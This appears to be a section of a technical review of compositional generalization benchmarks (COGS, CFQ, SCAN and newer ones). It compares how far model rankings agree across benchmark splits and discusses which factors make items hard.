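Reinforcement learning seems to improve Llama's CFQ score mostly by ranking correct queries higher. Fu and Liu sampled up to ten answers to each question in the third MCD split and counted the question as solved if any answer was right. With one attempt, fine-tuning alone scored 77.9 percent and reinforcement learning with the detailed reward scored 83.4. With ten attempts, they scored 83.3 and 83.6. The fine-tuned model could already produce nearly all of the same correct queries, but it often ranked a wrong one higher. Its wrong answers also contained more three-symbol sequences that were common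 in the training data. Contamination affects this comparison less than the absolute scores, because both methods start from the same pretrained model.

No current frontier model appears to have a published score on the COGS generalization set or on the MCD splits of CFQ. Results on other tasks cannot replace these scores, since two large models prompted in 2022 scored 8 and 95 percent on the same CFQ splits under different procedures. Some tests of prompted models use a different dataset with a similar name. *Learning to Substitute Components for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes COGS-QL, a variant with much simpler formulas designed for prompting. Scores on COGS-QL are not comparable with scores on the original COGS.

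## Whether different benchmarks agree

COGS, CFQ and most splits of SCAN withhold combinations of familiar parts from training. If these benchmarks measure the same ability, a model that beats another on one of them should usually beat it on the rest. Sun and colleagues tested this by training six kinds of model on 18 splits and comparing the models' rankings across splits.

### Comparing rankings

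The comparison covered eight splits of SCAN, the two test sets of COGS, and four splits each of GeoQuery and Spider, but not CFQ. Programs generated SCAN and COGS, while people wrote the questions in GeoQuery and Spider. Four of the 18 splits are random, and the others withhold words, patterns, lengths or compounds from training. The models were two LSTMs and a Transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained models T5 and BART, and Neural-BTG, which combines a parser with a sequence-to-sequence network. Each LSTM was trained five times per split, and each of the other models three times.

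The concurrence of two splits is the correlation between the models' scores on them. Nelson Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced this measure for question answering. Sun and colleagues mainly used Kendall's τ, which depends only on the order of the models. For each pair of models, one checks whether both splits put the same model ahead. If C pairs agree and D disagree among n models, and there are no ties, then

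τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Four of their models illustrate a value of 0.

| Model | COGS generalization set | SCAN length split |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 82.9% | 14.1% |
| Transformer | 56.1% | 0.0% |
| LSTM, one direction | 21.3% | 15.3% |
| LSTM, both directions | 14.8% | 11.8% |

The four models form six pairs. T5 beats the Transformer and the bidirectional LSTM on both splits, and the one-directional LSTM beats the bidirectional one on both. The other three pairs change order. The Transformer beats both LSTMs on COGS but loses to both on SCAN, and T5 beats the one-directional LSTM only on COGS. So τ = (3 − 3)/6 = 0, and knowing which of two models did better on COGS does not help predict which did better on SCAN. In general, the same model is ahead on both splits in (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs, which is 61 percent when τ is 0.22 and 88 percent when it is 0.76.

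| Splits compared | Average concurrence |
|---|---|
| Same split, different seeds | 0.76 |
| All pairs of different splits | 0.22 |
| Both human-written | 0.54 |
| Both synthetic | 0.22 |
| One human-written, one synthetic | 0.19 |
| Same dataset, different splitting methods | 0.38 |
| Different datasets, same splitting method | 0.32 |
| Length splits of different datasets | 0.16 |

Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7, the threshold for high concurrence. Five of those ten pair a random split with a compositional one, such as GeoQuery's standard split with Spider's TMCD split (0.83). Agreement between rankings may therefore reflect general skill at the task rather than a shared ability to handle new combinations.

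Sun and colleagues conclude that the source of the data matters more than the splitting method. The gap between 0.38 and 0.32 is too small to show this on its own, and the length splits are better evidence. All four datasets had a length split (Sun and colleagues made the one for COGS), but concurrence between these splits ranged from −0.09 for GeoQuery and SCAN to 0.54 for COGS and GeoQuery. The models also mostly ranked in a different order on SCAN than on NACS, a reversed version in which models recover the command from the actions. Replacing the withheld words in COGS with invented ones changed the ranking too, with a concurrence of about 0.6 between the old and new versions.

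The paper's conclusion that comparing datasets of the same type does not increase consistency holds for the synthetic datasets but not for the human-written ones, where consistency averaged 0.54. The synthetic result mostly reflects SCAN, because 44 of the 45 synthetic pairs include a SCAN split. COGS had the highest average agreement with the other datasets, at 0.36.

### Few models, ceilings and floors

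Such low values might be expected with only six models, some of which score near 0 or 100 percent. Six models make only 15 model pairs, so τ would have a standard deviation of about 0.35 even if two rankings were unrelated. Of the 720 possible orders, 20 would reach 0.7, so about four of the 153 benchmark pairs would pass that threshold by chance. Single values, such as the 0.54 for COGS and GeoQuery, therefore mean little. The averages are steadier, but they all depend on the same six models, so a different selection could move them together.

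Noise between runs also lowers agreement, but not enough to explain the result. A split's agreement with itself is 0.76. A rough version of the usual correction is to divide by this figure, which raises the average agreement only from 0.22 to 0.29.

Ceiling and floor effects are harder to dismiss. On SCAN's random split, five of the six models scored between 95 and 100 percent, and on its template split five scored between 0 and 1.1 percent. Sun and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.026 between concurrence and the average score of the two splits. That rules out a linear trend, but the correlation could also be near zero if agreement were low for very low and very high average scores and higher in between.

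Scores near the floor can create apparent agreement between benchmarks as well as hide real agreement. SCAN's template split and Spider's random split have a concurrence of 0.76, and the six models rank in the same order on both by mean score. But on the SCAN split, only about one point separates the second-best model from the worst, so the matching order probably does not reflect a common ability.

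The reply is weaker where rankings reverse by wide margins. The Transformer scores 35 points higher than the one-directional LSTM on COGS but 15 points lower on SCAN's length split. The two splits test different things, and the reversal probably happens because Transformers with absolute position encodings have trouble ending long SCAN outputs in the right place.

### Methods built for SCAN

Another test of agreement is whether a method that raises scores on one benchmark also raises them on another. Furrer and colleagues ran CGPS, a network designed for SCAN, on the MCD splits of SCAN and CFQ. CGPS gives each input word two vectors. One depends only on the word and determines what to output, and the other depends on the context and determines which word to attend to. The network can then apply what it learns about "twice" to any verb.

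| Model | SCAN "jump" | SCAN length | SCAN MCD | CFQ MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 0% | 14% | 6% | 15% |
| Transformer | 1% | 0% | 1% | 18% |
| CGPS | 99% | 20% | 2% | 7% |

CGPS nearly solved SCAN's "jump" split but did worse than both ordinary models on CFQ. It is the only SCAN-inspired method that Furrer and colleagues tried on CFQ. CGPS assumes that every output symbol comes from some input word, so they had to add input symbols to stand for parts of SPARQL such as `SELECT`. This may have lowered its accuracy on CFQ, but it can't explain why CGPS scored only 2 percent on SCAN's own MCD splits. CGPS did outperform the ordinary models on several of SCAN's other splits. When the training set never combined "around" with "right", for example, it scored 83 percent, compared with 53 for the Transformer and 0 for the LSTM.

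Bastings and colleagues had already suggested that SCAN rewards narrow solutions because its output symbols depend very little on one another, so a model can move a pointer along the command and translate word by word. In a CFQ query, by contrast, the clauses have to share variables, and one phrase in the question can affect several clauses.

More general improvements carried over better between benchmarks. T5-base scored 99.5 percent on "jump" and 31 percent on CFQ. The Evolved Transformer, which an automated search found using a translation task, scored about 3 points higher than the ordinary Transformer on CFQ.

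### Unseen local structures

Compound divergence gives one number for a whole split, so it can't explain why a model gets one question right and the next one wrong. In *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022) studied what makes individual items hard. They fine-tuned two sizes each of T5 and BART on compositional splits of several semantic parsing datasets, though not COGS or CFQ. On 75 to 87 percent of the items, all four models were right or all four were wrong. If each model's errors had fallen at random, the figure would have been 16 to 57 percent. Difficulty therefore depends mostly on the item and the training set, at least for these closely related models. This is compatible with the low concurrence above, since models that fail on largely the same items can still rank differently on different datasets.

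Their explanation starts from the output, which they treat as a tree of symbols. A local structure is a connected piece of two to four symbols, such as a function and its argument. An item should be hard if its output contains a local structure that never occurs in training, unless training has a similar one:

easiness(p) = min over structures s in p of [ max over training structures t of sim(s, t) ]

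The similarity is 1 for identical structures and 0 for structures that differ in more than one symbol. If they differ in exactly one, the similarity is the degree of overlap between the two symbols' surroundings in the training outputs. For example, if `exists` and `most` both occur under `and` and `or` (100 percent overlap) but share only one of the two symbols that occur beneath them (50 percent overlap), their similarity is 0.75. Because of the minimum, an item is rated as hard as its hardest piece.

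In one test item, the correct output has `exists` directly under `or`, a pairing that does not appear in the training data. All four models generated the long output correctly up to that point and then produced a wrong symbol.

The rule predicts such failures well. Bogin and colleagues measured the probability that a solved item is rated easier under the rule than a failed one. With the best structure size for each dataset, this probability was 0.93 on COVR, a synthetic dataset, and between 0.78 and 0.91 on the others. Predictions based on output length were no better than chance. They also compared how well the rule and compound divergence, in its TMCD form, predict average accuracy on a whole split, and the table gives the correlations.

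| Predictor | COVR, 124 splits | Overnight, 50 splits |
|---|---|---|
| Structures of 2 symbols | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Structures of up to 3 symbols | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Structures of up to 4 symbols | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Compound divergence | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Squaring the values in the last row shows that compound divergence accounts for 13 and 36 percent of the variation in accuracy, compared with the 81 to 88 percent that Keysers and colleagues found on CFQ. But Keysers and colleagues deliberately made splits that cover the whole range of divergence, and they computed it from the rules used to generate each question, not from the output alone. Compound divergence seems to be a good way to control how hard a CFQ split is, but it seems to predict accuracy less well on splits made in other ways.

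It leaves out similarity between structures. Bogin and colleagues made new COVR splits, and accuracy averaged 20 percent when they withheld whole groups of similar structures and 93 percent when they withheld only half of each group. On Overnight, the figures were 8 and 39 percent. These results are stronger evidence than the correlations because the researchers changed the supposed cause and accuracy changed with it.

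The rule would probably also predict trouble with "hedgehog" in COGS, because a word with one training example appears in few contexts and so can't look much like other nouns. This is an untested guess.

### The number of rules

Difficulty may also depend on how many rules a model has to learn from a given amount of data. In *-CFQ*, Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020) studied this by extending the CFQ grammar and generating up to 9.9 million questions from it. Their base version has 412 rules. One extension adds 326 rules, mainly for new words and relations, and another adds 43, mainly for new constructions. The largest version has both kinds and a total of 799 rules. They then trained Transformers of a fixed size on random splits for a fixed number of steps.

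The error rate fell as the training set grew and levelled off after 100,000 to 300,000 examples. For the largest grammar, it levelled off about three times as high as for the base grammar. The 43 rules for constructions produced nearly all of this increase by themselves, while the 326 rules for words and relations had a much smaller effect. The kind of rule therefore matters more than the number of rules. Tsarkov and colleagues suspect that the model's fixed size may also be responsible for the levelling off.

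Compound divergence can't explain these differences, because it is zero on a random split. The number of rules can't explain the effect of divergence either. In a separate experiment with almost the original CFQ rules, a divergence of only 0.2 raised the error rate to about ten times that of a random split, even with nearly 900,000 training examples. The two factors seem distinct, and divergence had the larger effect, but Tsarkov and colleagues did not vary them together.

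In the same experiment, the error rate at high divergence was still falling at the largest training sizes with the larger dataset, whereas on the original CFQ more data helped little at high divergence beyond about 80,000 examples. Some of the failure on MCD splits may therefore come from a shortage of data.

Extra rules can also hurt accuracy. Tsarkov and colleagues kept a fixed test set of base questions and added training questions from the extended grammars. This helped when the model had 10,000 base examples. With 100,000, adding millions of other questions raised the error rate, because the relevant examples had become a small share of the total. Repeating the base examples until they made up half of the training data mostly prevented the increase.

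### Human-written text

A concurrence of 0.19 between synthetic and human-written splits suggests that scores on synthetic questions are weak predictors of how models will rank on natural ones. Overnight, one of the datasets that Bogin and colleagues used, allows a cleaner comparison because it has two versions with the same outputs and the same splits. A program wrote the questions in the first version, and people rephrased them in the second. T5-base scored 59 percent on the first and 24 percent on the second. Both versions withhold the same combinations, so the 35-point difference comes from the wording, including any mistakes people made in rephrasing. A model that can combine parts in template English may still fail to recognize those parts in ordinary English.

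Shaw and colleagues found the same problem with NQG, a parser that learns a grammar from the training examples. It scored 100 percent on all the SCAN splits they tried, including the length and MCD splits, but 41 percent on the TMCD split of GeoQuery and 0.5 percent on that of Spider. T5-base scored 54 and 61 percent on those two splits. NQG failed on GeoQuery mostly because it had no rules that fitted the question. It produced an output for 44 percent of the questions, and 94 percent of those outputs were correct. When T5 answered the questions NQG could not, the combined system scored 57 percent on GeoQuery, slightly better than T5 alone.

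Progress on SCAN has carried over to real text in some conditions. In *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021) modified how a Transformer relates words to one another. Their model learns how much weight to give nearby words and has a gate that can reduce the effect of the whole mechanism. This raised accuracy on "jump" from 3 to 43 percent. In German-to-English translation, with plenty of data, the new model did no better than the ordinary one, partly because they had chosen this modification for matching the ordinary Transformer there. On the much smaller Nepali and Sinhala datasets, the new model improved BLEU, a standard translation score, by 4 to 13 percent.

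They also built a split from debates in the European Parliament. Some French adjectives go before the noun and others after it. In training, each of eight nouns occurred with only one adjective, so "response" occurred only with "specific", which follows the noun in French. The test sentences required "new response", where the adjective comes first. A translation counted as correct if it contained the expected adjective and noun in any order, because the models usually erred by dropping or replacing the adjective. The test has only 659 sentences, but it is the closest natural counterpart to "jump", and the SCAN-inspired change made the model 14 percent more accurate on it.

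### Newer benchmarks of the same design

Researchers have kept the basic design and tried to control it better. In *CompoST*, Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025) apply it to questions over DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia. They start from a small network of connected facts and write a question and a SPARQL query for the whole network and for every connected part. They put the small questions in the training set and the large ones in the test set. For example, a model might be trained on "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?" and a question about the parent of Malia Obama, then tested on a question that joins the two.

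Schmidt and colleagues know which smaller questions cover all the parts of each large question, so they can check whether the model answered those correctly. They count a failure on the large question as a failure to combine only if the model got the parts right. They score an answer by running the model's query and the reference query and comparing the results, rather than comparing the queries' symbols. COGS and CFQ don't check, for individual items, whether the model got the parts right.

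The best fine-tuned model, GPT-4o-mini, had an average F-score of 0.45 when training included questions with up to 75 percent of a network's facts, 0.26 with up to 50 percent, and 0.09 with up to 25 percent. When the prompt contained examples covering every part, no model exceeded 0.57. All the models date from 2024, so these figures do not cover current ones. The test questions are also always larger than the training questions, which mixes the effect of new combinations with that of greater length. MCD splits partly avoid this problem.

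*COGITAO* tests compositional generalization with images instead of language. A model receives a grid of coloured objects and a list of operations, such as "move up, then rotate", and has to draw the result. There are 28 operations, and each can follow any other. In one setting, models train on single operations and some pairs, and are tested on other pairs of the same operations. Other settings keep the operations fixed and change only the surroundings, for example by adding objects or enlarging the grid. COGS separates these two kinds of novelty less cleanly, because more deeply nested sentences are also longer.

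The paper repeats every setting with five different selections of operations and three seeds each. This shows how much a result depends on what was withheld, which can't be measured in COGS with its single "hedgehog". The models were small, with about a million parameters, and trained from scratch. They solved 79 to 90 percent of the grids with more objects than in training but at most 0.1 percent of those with new pairs of operations. They solved 17 to 81 percent of the grids with familiar pairs, so the weakest models had not learned the original task well.
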